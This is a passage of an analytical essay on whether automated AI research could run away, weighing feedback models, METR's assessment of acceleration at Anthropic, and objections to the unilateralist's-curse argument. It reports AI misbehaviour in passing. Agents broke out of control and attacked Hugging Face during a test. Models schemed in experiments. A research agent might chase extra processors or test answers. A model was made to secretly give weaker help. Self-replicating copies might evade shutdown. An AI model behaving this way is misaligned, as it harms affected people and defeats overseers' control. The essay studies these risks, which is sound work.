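Thresholds of that sort need somebody to watch for the signal and act on it, and an outsider's loop may have nobody doing that. But it still helps to judge the configuration and not just the model, by asking who sets the goal, who judges the results, whether the improved model does the next round of research, and who can stop the run. The more of these roles the AI system fills, the closer the loop is to strong recursion.

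### A model of the feedback

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI systems able to do all of AI research could start a runaway feedback loop without any additional computer chips. The argument rests on a relation that fits on one line:

S = I^r

S is the software level, meaning how much ability people can get out of a fixed amount of compute. I is the total research effort so far, and r is the return to that effort. If doubling I doubles S, r is 1. If doubling I quadruples S, r is 2.

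Suppose that AI systems do the research. Better software then means more or better researchers on the same chips, so the pace of research rises in proportion to S. To double S, the accumulated effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the researchers work twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

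2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

With r = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but the work goes twice as fast, so it takes 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much effort, so it takes twice as long even at double the speed. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month and gives the time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold improvement.

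| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the model implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 3.4 months at r = 2. That can't happen, so the model must stop applying somewhere, but it can't be used to work out where.

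Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Eth and Davidson conclude that the return could be high enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that r equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, if both have been growing steadily. The estimates they collect for the yearly gain in efficiency include threefold, 3.5-fold and tenfold. For research effort, they give the headcount of leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year but is only a rough guide to the number of researchers, and the total stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold a year. Depending on which figures are paired, r ranges from about 0.9 to 3.3.

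Some of that spread comes from definitions, since the threefold figure covers only the first stage of training and the tenfold figure covers everything. But the estimates still range from growth that gradually dies out to growth that explodes. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, attributes the experts' disagreement to empirical work that has so far relied on flawed data and models.

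*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up that Davidson worked on, gives about a 60% chance that, once AI has taken over the research, software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. It gives about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into less than one. These estimates come from what the paper calls an extremely basic model, and it expresses little confidence in the specific numbers. They also assume the research has a great deal of compute, which an outsider doesn't have.

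### What a small amount of compute does to the first doubling

AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A model can account for this by also making the pace of research proportional to compute raised to the power k. At k = 1, halving compute halves the pace. At k = 0.5, it reduces the pace to about 71%, because clever researchers can partly make up for fewer experiments.

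An actor with a thousandth of a laboratory's compute then takes 1,000 times as long to complete the first doubling at k = 1, and about 32 times as long at k = 0.5. If the laboratory takes four months, which is near the fast end of the estimates above, the outsider takes 333 years at k = 1 and about ten and a half years at k = 0.5. Even at k = 0.25, where compute hardly matters, the first doubling takes nearly two years. A high r shortens only the doublings after the first. Nobody knows the true value of k. One attempt to estimate how far researchers can substitute for experiments was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

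A thousandth of a leading lab's compute is also a generous assumption. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The start-up Recursive's cloud order of $410 million is about one two-thousandth of that. Both sums cover several years, and much of Anthropic's compute serves customers, so the gap in research compute is probably smaller. Still, an actor with a thousandth would resemble one of the best-funded start-ups in the field. Someone with $10,000 to spend has about one eighty-millionth of what Anthropic has committed.

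An outsider who wants a more generally capable model would do better to wait for open models to improve. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If laboratories double their software level every four months and open developers keep pace behind them, a model about one doubling better will be free to download in about four months. An uncontrolled attempt adds to general ability only if it improves models faster than that, which in this model of software progress takes nearly as much compute as a laboratory has.

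Small-scale research may also find less. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training ran at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. They also describe how a loop can look explosive and then stall. If training consists of two processes that cost the same and AI can improve only one, making that one free would halve the total cost, and then the gains would end. Some parts also have a ceiling, since a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get only twice as fast. They call the result a growth spurt, and they expect the largest boosts where results are easy to check, which is where overnight loops work best. Rapid gains in the first week are therefore weak evidence that progress is compounding.

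The model leaves out several things that would help an outsider:

- Copying others' advances. An outsider can raise S in an afternoon by applying a published technique or downloading a better model. Copying takes them up to the public frontier and no further, so it shortens the wait without starting a runaway.
- Cheaper training. A run at the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations costs at least $70 million now. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an equally capable model will cost $10,000 to train in about eight years. At tenfold a year it will take less than four. By then laboratories will presumably have much stronger models.
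- Stolen compute. Someone who moves from one processor to a thousand speeds up by a factor of 1,000 at k = 1 and 32 at k = 0.5. The owner of a thousand processors will probably notice that they are busy.
- Pooling. A thousand actors with a thousandth each could match a laboratory if they shared everything and never duplicated one another's work. For people with $10,000 each, it would take 80 million of them.

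Eth and Davidson consider two bottlenecks. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and many experiments are expensive. They think both have workarounds. According to a summary of their paper, better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could get progressively faster. Outsiders could benefit too, but they start from a much slower pace.

The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that it assumes the present way of building AI. In an earlier Hyperdimensional post, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Ball imagines a laboratory where most researchers look for gains within the current approach and a minority look for new approaches. Automated researchers might find ten times as many gains within the current approach, twice as many, or only a fifth more. He treats what they would find in the search for new approaches as speculation.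 A new approach that needed very little compute would make k almost irrelevant, and every holder of an open model could then use it. Outsiders could conceivably find one, but laboratories would be more likely to find it first because they run vastly more experiments. They might not tell anyone if they did.

### What happened at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from a company with far more compute than any outsider. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

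The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the company's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other choices of method gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does not yet contribute much on its own.

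Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the removal makes METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details risked giving others a roadmap. If he is right, some of what separates a laboratory from an outsider is knowledge that could leak, and copying matters more than it does in the feedback model.

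Critics also dispute what the doubling means. Ball suspects that the well-specified tasks are very often specified by human researchers following their managers' objectives. He adds that inference compute matters as well as training compute, because Anthropic's agents use it to write code and design experiments, and every leading laboratory has expanded it enormously. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that the scores come from tests with automatically checkable answers, and that companies now train models specifically to produce such answers. Better scores therefore don't necessarily bring the skills that open-ended research requires. He points to the shadow evaluations, in which agents kept working on ideas that had plainly failed, and compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own speaker.

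METR concedes part of this. It says it may have overstated the acceleration because the index focuses on checkable tasks and because growth at Anthropic was unusually slow in the earlier period. METR may also have understated the acceleration, since some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes lagged behind real-world effects.

Other measures at Anthropic are much larger. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output,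 and noted that colleagues disagree. If a twelvefold gain in productivity went with a doubling of progress, progress rose with little more than the fourth root of productivity. Informal polls are poor evidence, but a gap this wide is what one would expect if faster workers still have to wait to run experiments. An outsider with plenty of AI labour but only one processor would wait much longer.

Anthropic's statements have moved towards METR's figure. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),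 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

In an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, though it said it had not found any current model to be over the threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, the company also warned that models could improve faster than it can develop and test safety measures, and admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration at once. Companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such a document, and a commercial reason to look formidable, so I would not read the wording too closely. But the admission that it was sometimes late to recognise an acceleration is harder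 to explain as salesmanship, and a hobbyist with one log file would be in a worse position to notice one.

### Does the feedback sustain itself?

A doubled pace is compatible with feedback that would die out if left alone. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI capabilities speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff and compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

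(return to research) × (how much better AI raises research effort) × (how much better algorithms raise AI capability) > 1

The first term is r. Eth and Davidson's simple model in effect sets the product of the other two to 1, because it assumes that AI does all the research and that research effort grows as fast as software improves. While people still do part of the work, those two terms can be much smaller.

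Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch index of capability raises research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much faster engineers work. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by about four, and a 9% gain by about 2.4. By these estimates, the feedback is about 60% as strong as the condition requires.

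The estimate is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation, stress that the 9% has been rising, and do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Cunningham works at METR, which also funded the paper, so the groups behind the two results are connected. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

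An outsider's prospects depend heavily on whether the feedback is above or below the threshold. Below it, progress continues only while somebody adds chips, staff or data. A laboratory adds all three every month, but a person with a fixed budget can't, so an unattended run slows down. Above it, the run would keep accelerating, from a starting pace set by the outsider's compute. Laboratories would reach that point much earlier, and what happened to outsiders would depend largely on what the laboratories had built by then.

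Faster progress at the laboratories affects outsiders more directly through the open models they can download. If open developers stay four months behind while progress runs at twice its old speed, each new open model improves on the last by more than before. It is also further behind the frontier, because four months now bring as much progress as eight months used to.

### Harms that need no runaway growth

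Most of the harms an uncontrolled attempt could cause today do not depend on r. The table sorts the main ones, and its entries are rough judgements.

| Harm | Improvement needed | Compute needed | Could others undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway improvement | Feedback above the threshold | Close to a laboratory's | Probably not |
| A specialised dangerous model, published | Modest, in one skill | Up to a few thousand processor-hours | No |
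| Copies that keep themselves running | Enough to pay for or steal compute | One or a few processors per copy | Partly, with effort |
| A break-in during the run | None | Very little | Usually |

The most plausible irreversible harm from an outsider with modest resources is the release of a specialised model, because nobody can recall a model once it has been posted online. After a user removes the safeguards, the research loop only has to improve one skill, and fine-tuning for one skill takes few resources, as the jump in Qwen3.6-35B's research score showed. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk from automated AI research, which includes the spread of powerful models as well as faster progress.

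How dangerous an unattended loop is depends on the skill it trains, because the loop needs a score that a program can compute. A program can check whether an attempt to break into a test computer worked, but finding out whether a pathogen has become more dangerous requires someone to do laboratory work. Hacking ability is therefore much easier to improve overnight than knowledge of biological weapons, although a person who supplied good data could still train a model in that knowledge by hand.

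The gain also has to be large enough to matter. If the starting model rarely succeeds at a dangerous task, doubling its success rate does little. If it is already close to being useful to an attacker, a small improvement may be enough. Evaluators should therefore fine-tune the model as well as they can, measure how far it still is from the dangerous level in each skill, and compare that gap with what a loop typically adds in a few thousand processor-hours. They should also check whether a skilled person could already get the same result without the loop. If so, automation still increases the number of people who can, possibly by a lot.

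The other way a modest system could become a lasting problem is autonomous replication and adaptation, in which it copies itself, obtains resources and adjusts to obstacles without help. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested the component skills separately. One obstacle in such tests is obtaining the model's own weights, which a developer normally guards, but an open-weight model can download them. Testers should allow for this when they apply a closed model's results to an open one.

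Even if a system passed every component test, that would not show it could survive outside a laboratory, where it would have to keep paying for hardware. Running a model that fits on one H100 costs about $1,800 to $2,200 a month at current rental prices, and the system must earn or steal that money while providers close its accounts. As an invented example, suppose each copy pays for an average of 0.9 further copies before somebody shuts it down. One escaped copy then leads to about ten in all before the line dies out. If each copy pays for 1.1, the population can grow indefinitely.

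A research loop could matter here even without an intelligence explosion. A slight improvement in earning money or avoiding shutdown could raise the average number of new copies each copy makes from 0.9 to 1.1, which is enough for the population to grow. Nobody has measured that number for a real model, and it would fall as providers and the police learned to recognise the copies.

AI agents can break into computer systems without first improving themselves, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July during a hacking test. An unattended research agent trying to raise its score might likewise look for more processors or for the answers to its test, and a downloaded model with its refusals removed has fewer safeguards against doing so. Companies can usually repair such damage, at a cost, but they cannot undo the theft of data.

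## How to test whether the most reckless actor decides the outcome

Even if a reckless person starts a dangerous run, other people may still be able to limit the harm. The fifth premise of the worst-actor argument is that nobody can prevent the harm in time or offset it afterwards. Most objections to the argument dispute this premise. Some critics expect the leading laboratories to reach dangerous capabilities first, or a shortage of compute to stop everyone else, or well-controlled AI systems to protect people from uncontrolled ones. Other critics accept that someone reckless could do great harm, but think that a large laboratory is the actor to fear, or that a world with fewer unilateralists would be worse.

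### Laboratories get there first

Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the *AI 2027* scenario, makes this case in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026). He estimates that the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years, and he expects this to continue. If the closed models are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what their developers intend, and an open model turns out to be dangerous, the closed models will have six months to warn people, prepare and work out a strategy. He thinks the balance between attack and defence will favour the defenders even after that.

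Alexander admits in the same essay that nobody knows how to align AI. He takes some comfort from this, since hobbyists can hardly ruin a situation that the big companies don't have under control either. That is a fair point about blame, but a six-month lead offers much less protection if the laboratories haven't solved alignment. It means only that the first uncontrolled system will probably be theirs.

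The *AI 2027* side went further in replies to the second forum post on open models, *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don't...*. One reply argued that a year's lag during an intelligence explosion "means irrelevance." Kokotajlo guessed that in 2028 some minor laboratory might release an open model as good as the best closed model of February 2027. By then, in the scenario, large numbers of superintelligent systems would be working in the economy and the armed forces. He thought they could limit the damage even from mirror life, an organism built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules, which in the scenario could destroy the biosphere.

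The writer of the post asked how a rogue system could threaten humanity in 2028 but not deserve a mention in 2029, when members of the public would have equally capable systems and many would run them without safeguards. The reply was that it depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. This reply is consistent, because a system's danger depends on what opposes it, but it relies on a fast takeoff. If the software level doubles every twelve months, a developer with a six-month lead gets 1.4 times as much out of the same compute as the follower. That figure rises to 2.8 if the level doubles every four months, and to 64 if it doubles every month.

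Nothing like a monthly doubling is under way. Anthropic's progress in 2026 was roughly twice its earlier rate, and the feedback still seemed too weak to sustain itself. The *AI 2027* reply may be right about a period that has not begun, but for now a lead of a few months gives the laboratories an advantage, though not a decisive one.

Kokotajlo also doubted that many groups want to build an engineered virus, but said he would worry much more if somebody showed him, say, ten groups that had the motive and lacked only the know-how. The same test gives more reason to worry about AI research, because start-ups have openly raised billions of dollars to run the loop and hobbyists run it for fun.

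A warning also has to prompt a response. In 2024 the forum poster asked several researchers why they worried less about losing control of open models than of laboratory models. The most common answer was that laboratories would encounter the danger first and the world would then react. His first post, from 2025, describes four ways this could fail.

- **The laboratory may keep quiet.** His doubts about voluntary reports have proved partly right. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their agents' breakouts in 2026, but Anthropic also kept back much of METR's evidence.
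- **Researchers may disagree about what they have found.** No agreed standard defines a serious control risk. Experiments in 2024 caught leading models scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals of their own, and researchers disputed whether this was worth worrying about. Senior policymakers, in his view, showed almost no concern.
- **Other developers may go on releasing models.** The mood has if anything moved in this direction. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that signed a letter in July 2026 in support of open weights, including NVIDIA, Amazon and, somewhat later, OpenAI.
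- **Governments may not stop them.** Even the fairly modest provisions on open models in California's SB 1047 set off a strong reaction from industry in 2024. A national ban would also leave other countries free to decide differently. Bostrom and colleagues note that when everyone defers to national law, the curse reappears among the nations, because the country that thinks best of the step is the likeliest to allow it.

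Alexander has an answer to the last of these. He thinks voters and governments would much rather react to a disaster than prepare for one, so he would save political effort for dangers that give no early warning. He expects hacking and bioterrorism to give warning, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and the first small AI-assisted attack will make governments panic and ban everything. The median number of deaths in the incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism by non-state groups is zero. He grants that attempts are so rare, and progress so fast, that AI could go from the twofold to the thousandfold improvement without anyone attempting an attack.

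His reasoning fits automated research less well. A ban after the first shock would stop new releases, but the models already published would remain available and people would keep improving them. A commenter on the 2025 post pointed out that by February 2025 about a thousand worked examples were enough to turn the largest Llama 3, which Meta had released the previous July, into a reasoning model. Alexander counts takeover by a superintelligent AI among the dangers that give no warning, since such a system would try to hide its intentions until it was ready. He is calm about that danger from open-weight models only because he expects closed models to be ahead.

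The objection therefore depends on whether the laboratories' lead, in ability as well as time, is big enough for somebody to use a warning to build protections before open models catch up. The objection also fails if the leading systems are out of control.

### What a slowdown does to the lead

Slowing down the leading laboratories, as people who fear them often want, can shrink the lead that protects everyone from open models. The lead shrinks more if open developers work things out for themselves than if they mostly copy the leaders, because independent developers keep advancing during a slowdown, while those who copy soon run out of things to copy.

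Measure the lead G in months of progress at normal speed. Suppose the leaders run at a fraction s of normal speed for T months, and a share f of open developers' progress comes from copying them. The lead afterwards is

G − T × (1 − s) × (1 − f)

For a six-month lead and a year at half speed, the last column of the table gives the time open models would then need to reach the closed models' current level if the slowdown continued.

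| Share of open progress that comes from copying | Lead after a year | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 months | 0 months |
| Half | 3 months | 4 months |
| All | 6 months | 12 months |

In the bottom row, the slowdown helps on both counts, because the followers slow down too and everyone has longer to prepare. In the top row, it eliminates the lead. The true share is above zero, since open developers train their models on the output of stronger ones, but nobody seems to have measured it. It may also change during a slowdown. A laboratory that stops training but keeps selling access to its best model gives others as much to copy as before.

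The pauses so far have been too short to test whether the most reckless actor decides the outcome. OpenAI's two-week pause in August would have delayed it by at most half a month, and if only one company pauses, another closed laboratory may take the lead. A long slowdown by all the leading closed laboratories, but none of the open developers, would be a better test.

*It Is Untenable* argues that slowdowns also make some catastrophes more likely, because these need much less capable AI than a takeover does and the world has to wait longer for "the superintelligent AI policeman" to arrive. This is right if protection has to come from stronger AI, but not for protections that people can build without it, such as repairing software, screening orders for synthetic DNA or training hospital staff, because a slowdown gives people more time to finish them before the dangerous models appear.

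Anyone who relies on the laboratories' lead can therefore consistently welcome a slowdown only if it also covers open developers, or if people use the extra time for defences that don't depend on that lead.

### Compute decides

In a footnote to his essay, Alexander explains why he and others objected to OpenAI's 2016 plan to publish its work. They expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with a copy could be "their own frontier lab." Progress has since turned out to take enormous amounts of compute, and he writes that people with an open model can now use it but not improve it.

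The last claim is too strong, because outsiders do improve open models, sometimes a great deal. Fine-tuning, for example, more than doubled Qwen3.6-35B's score on AI research tasks. Alexander needs only the weaker claim that outsiders cannot push past the frontier. The difference in compute supports this, since an actor with a thousandth of a laboratory's compute would probably take years to achieve the first doubling, which takes the laboratory months.

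Three developments could make even the weaker claim false. One is an unexpected, cheap method. A commenter on *It Is Untenable* wrote that reasoning training gave him "a nasty shock". He had assumed that better models would always need bigger training runs, which require large data centers that governments could find and, if frightened enough, shut down. Then developers worked out how to train existing models to reason, sometimes for less than $5,000. One $4,500 fine-tune made a tiny model competitive with the best models at high school mathematics, although it remained hopeless at everything else. He worried that one good paper might show any serious laboratory how to turn a mid-sized model into a weak form of general AI.

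In his example, the low-budget developers were copying a method, and the gain he describes covered a single subject. The example shows that a lead can vanish within months once others know what to do, but not that outsiders can get ahead. About nine months later, another reader asked him whether events had borne him out. He replied that he couldn't tell, because he did not know how much of the newer Claude models' improvement came from scale.

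Well-funded start-ups or a state might also obtain the compute. Such an actor can save much of the cost of catching up, because a follower who obtains the last in a series of models, each used to build the next, does not have to pay for the earlier ones. Laboratories can limit this by keeping their best models to themselves, as most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected. A follower would then need a theft, a leak or a developer willing to share the model.

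The third possibility is that the harm doesn't require being at the frontier. A malicious user needs hardly any compute to get instructions for a weapon and some help when an experiment goes wrong. Limited compute restricts how many agents an attacker can run at once, but it protects much less against a modest gain in one dangerous skill.

The objection would clearly fail if a group with a few hundred processors published an open model that beat the best closed models across general tests, using a method the laboratories didn't have. Weaker evidence against it would be a series of discoveries on small models that laboratories then found worked just as well on their largest ones, because small-scale research could then substitute for large-scale research.

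### Controlled models can defend against uncontrolled ones

A researcher who works on ways for developers to reduce the risk from misaligned AI replied to the 2025 forum post. He thought the world would be better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, had aligned or controlled their models, even if other people were running misaligned ones without safeguards. The aligned or controlled models could help repel attacks from the misaligned ones, compete with them for resources, and do research, including safety research.

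This reply is more modest than Alexander's because it doesn't require every laboratory to succeed, and it treats harm as a contest in which one side's strength can offset the other's recklessness. A commenter on *It Is Untenable* suggests that even a closed model with bad intentions might help, because if a government asked it to test open models for danger, it would gain nothing by risking exposure to protect a rival.

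Cybersecurity offers some encouragement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, points out that programs for finding software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and the tools became a normal part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers briefly had the upper hand, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

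*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a forum post, gives the fullest answer to the hope that good AI will stop bad AI. A defensive system that obeys its owners also has to obey the law. The post considers how such a system might act as a security company, a police force, an army, a secret service or an adviser to a head of government. The company may protect its clients' machines but has few legal options outside them. The police can act only on their own territory and only after someone has broken a law. An army that acts abroad may start a war. A rogue system can break into servers, steal money and pay or deceive people into helping it. But defenders may have more money and staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities.

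The legal limit matters a great deal for unattended research. Running a loop on a home computer is generally legal, and the person running it may believe it is harmless. Under the rules the post describes, nobody could stop the run against its owner's wishes until it broke a law. By then, a defender would usually be reacting to a system that was already spreading, possibly from a country whose police weren't interested.

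According to what the post calls the single domain theorem, if an attacker can win in one field and that win is enough to take over, the defenders' success in every other field doesn't help them. As an invented example, suppose that an attack in any of five fields has to get past three independent layers of defence, each of which stops 80% of attempts. Only 0.8% of attempts in any one field succeed, and an attacker who tries all five once has about a 4% chance of succeeding somewhere. But if one field has a single layer that stops only 20% of attempts, a sensible attacker targets that field and succeeds four times out of five. Repeated attempts also help the attacker, since a hundred separate attempts against the three good layers would have a 55% chance of at least one success.

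In a table it describes as speculative, the post rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, and it leaves the overall balance uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful because an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and have the practical skill, and governments can make each of these steps harder now. The two suggest measures such as better screening of synthetic biology orders, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

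Whether controlled models can offset the most reckless actor thus depends on the field where defence is weakest. Defence looks plausible against break-ins and copies of a system that need to earn money, where people can find and repair most of the damage. It looks much worse against a published model with a dangerous biological skill. An evaluator should ask which field the model is likely to help with and who would be on the other side.

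### The worst actor may be a large laboratory

The next objection is that even if the worst actor decides the outcome, that actor may not be the most careless one, since a fairly careful laboratory can still pose a greater overall risk than a careless hobbyist. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who writes as antirez, thinks that AI could lead to human extinction, but he sees the danger in a few chief executives who lack the background and legitimacy for the decisions they are making, not in open models. The July letter for open weights says, as Willison quotes it, that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail", so relying on them alone is not inherently safe. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that open models make more useful, but the breakouts of 2026 support their point.

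In June 2026, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI education project fast.ai, proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else should be free to use it that way (quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, 2026). He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and that no company would gain a dangerous advantage in power. He added that he doesn't want to slow self-improving AI at all and would rather open it up to as many people as possible. His point was that a company that calls for a slowdown while it has the best model should start with itself.

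He was reacting to Anthropic, which had just announced the opposite. According to the documentation for Claude Fable 5, the model would secretly give less effective help with requests about building frontier language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of its traffic, and said it wanted to avoid speeding up the actors most willing to break its terms. It was applying the worst-actor argument to a closed model while exempting itself. Anthropic backed down after an outcry from researchers.

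Howard's rule would not stop the frontier from advancing, though. A rival could use the top model to build a better one. The rival would then be the leader and have to stop, and the old leader could use the new model to overtake it. The frontier would advance perhaps more slowly, and the companies would stay closer together. The leader would also have to sell its best research tool to its competitors and give up using it, and outsiders could not see whether it had. The proposal does not require open weights, so a leader that offered access through its own servers could still cut off a customer whose loop got out of control.

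Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly against keeping powerful AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they use "nonproliferation" for any policy that limits how many actors have powerful AI, such as licences to build models or a ban on open weights. They think such policies are hard to enforce because the technical knowledge is already widespread, and harmful even when they work because they concentrate the market and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts.

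Their 2026 essay adds that nuclear nonproliferation has worked, at great cost, partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that the gap between the best models and the publicly available ones is a few months at most. If restriction delays access by only a few months, the urgent task is to be ready by then. They also fear that governments would move from restricting open models to controlling what researchers publish. In the 1990s, the American government treated encryption software as an arms export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later dropped these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

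They concede the main point against them, which is that some ways of building resilience, such as fostering open models, would help if AI is a normal technology but "risk unleashing out-of-control superintelligence" if it isn't. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. They also admit that governments have so far done little to make society more resilient, and that this makes sweeping restrictions tempting.

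Part of their case also assumes that users are careful. They think catastrophic misalignment is unlikely because an organisation tries a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and a system with bad judgement would fail early. A hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards and leaves it running overnight skips that testing. They do say in the 2026 essay that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of adopting a technology, and the same is true of someone who is merely careless.

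*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project team that wrote *AI 2027*, rejects the view that advanced AI will spread slowly. It expects a profound jump in capabilities, perhaps within two to ten years, which might leave no time to change course.

Much of this corrects the worst-actor argument without refuting it. The risks from a laboratory and from outsiders add up, so finding that the laboratory's is larger doesn't make the outsiders' smaller. It does change how much a restriction on open models would help. If outsiders account for a tenth of the total risk, stopping all of them leaves nine tenths, and perhaps more if the restriction also removes outside researchers who find faults in the laboratories' work. The objection is decisive only if the laboratories dominate the total or if a restriction would make them noticeably more reckless.

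### The curse proves too much

History remembers many lone actors fondly, which is odd if they do so much harm. Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist’s “curse” is mostly good*, lists people who acted against the prevailing opinion or the rules of their time, among them Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands. Such people already have to contend with pressure to conform, loyalty to friends, punishments ranging from lost promotions to execution, and the difficulty of finding a better way of doing things. A general principle of conformity would add another obstacle. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, he thinks that people already understand the danger and that well-meaning loners play a minor part.

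Bostrom and colleagues, who introduced the unilateralist's curse, concede that it is not at all clear from history that universal conformity to their principle would have helped. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret.

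They answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. The right group to consult may also be wider than the people able to act, and many outsiders might have voted for Ellsberg's leak. They also suggest that the curse may have done good in the past by accident, if scholars were so deferential that an extra push towards acting alone brought them closer to the right amount of independence. They suspect that this changed after the Enlightenment. Scientists now win prizes for being first and original, so little may now hold them back. This seems even truer of AI, where a developer who releases a strong open model earns praise, customers and imitators.

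In the comments on Hornbein's post, several readers replied that unilateral action stops being good once technologies can do irreversible worldwide harm, as newer ones can. One contrasted machine guns, which somebody else would have invented slightly later, with inventions that could permanently settle humanity's future. Another objected that every age has said this about its own inventions. The exchange was inconclusive, but Hornbein reasonably asks people who want inaction to argue from specific harms rather than a vague rule. For automated research, that means estimating how far an uncontrolled attempt could get.

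Armstrong thinks the argument for the unilateralist's curse is right in theory, but that institutions often deal with the problem in practice. For example, a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, even though competitors may have looked at the same molecule and hesitated, because drug development has many later stages to catch dangerous products. Similarly, a market needs entrepreneurs who are mostly wrong, because their failures do little harm and their successes benefit everyone.

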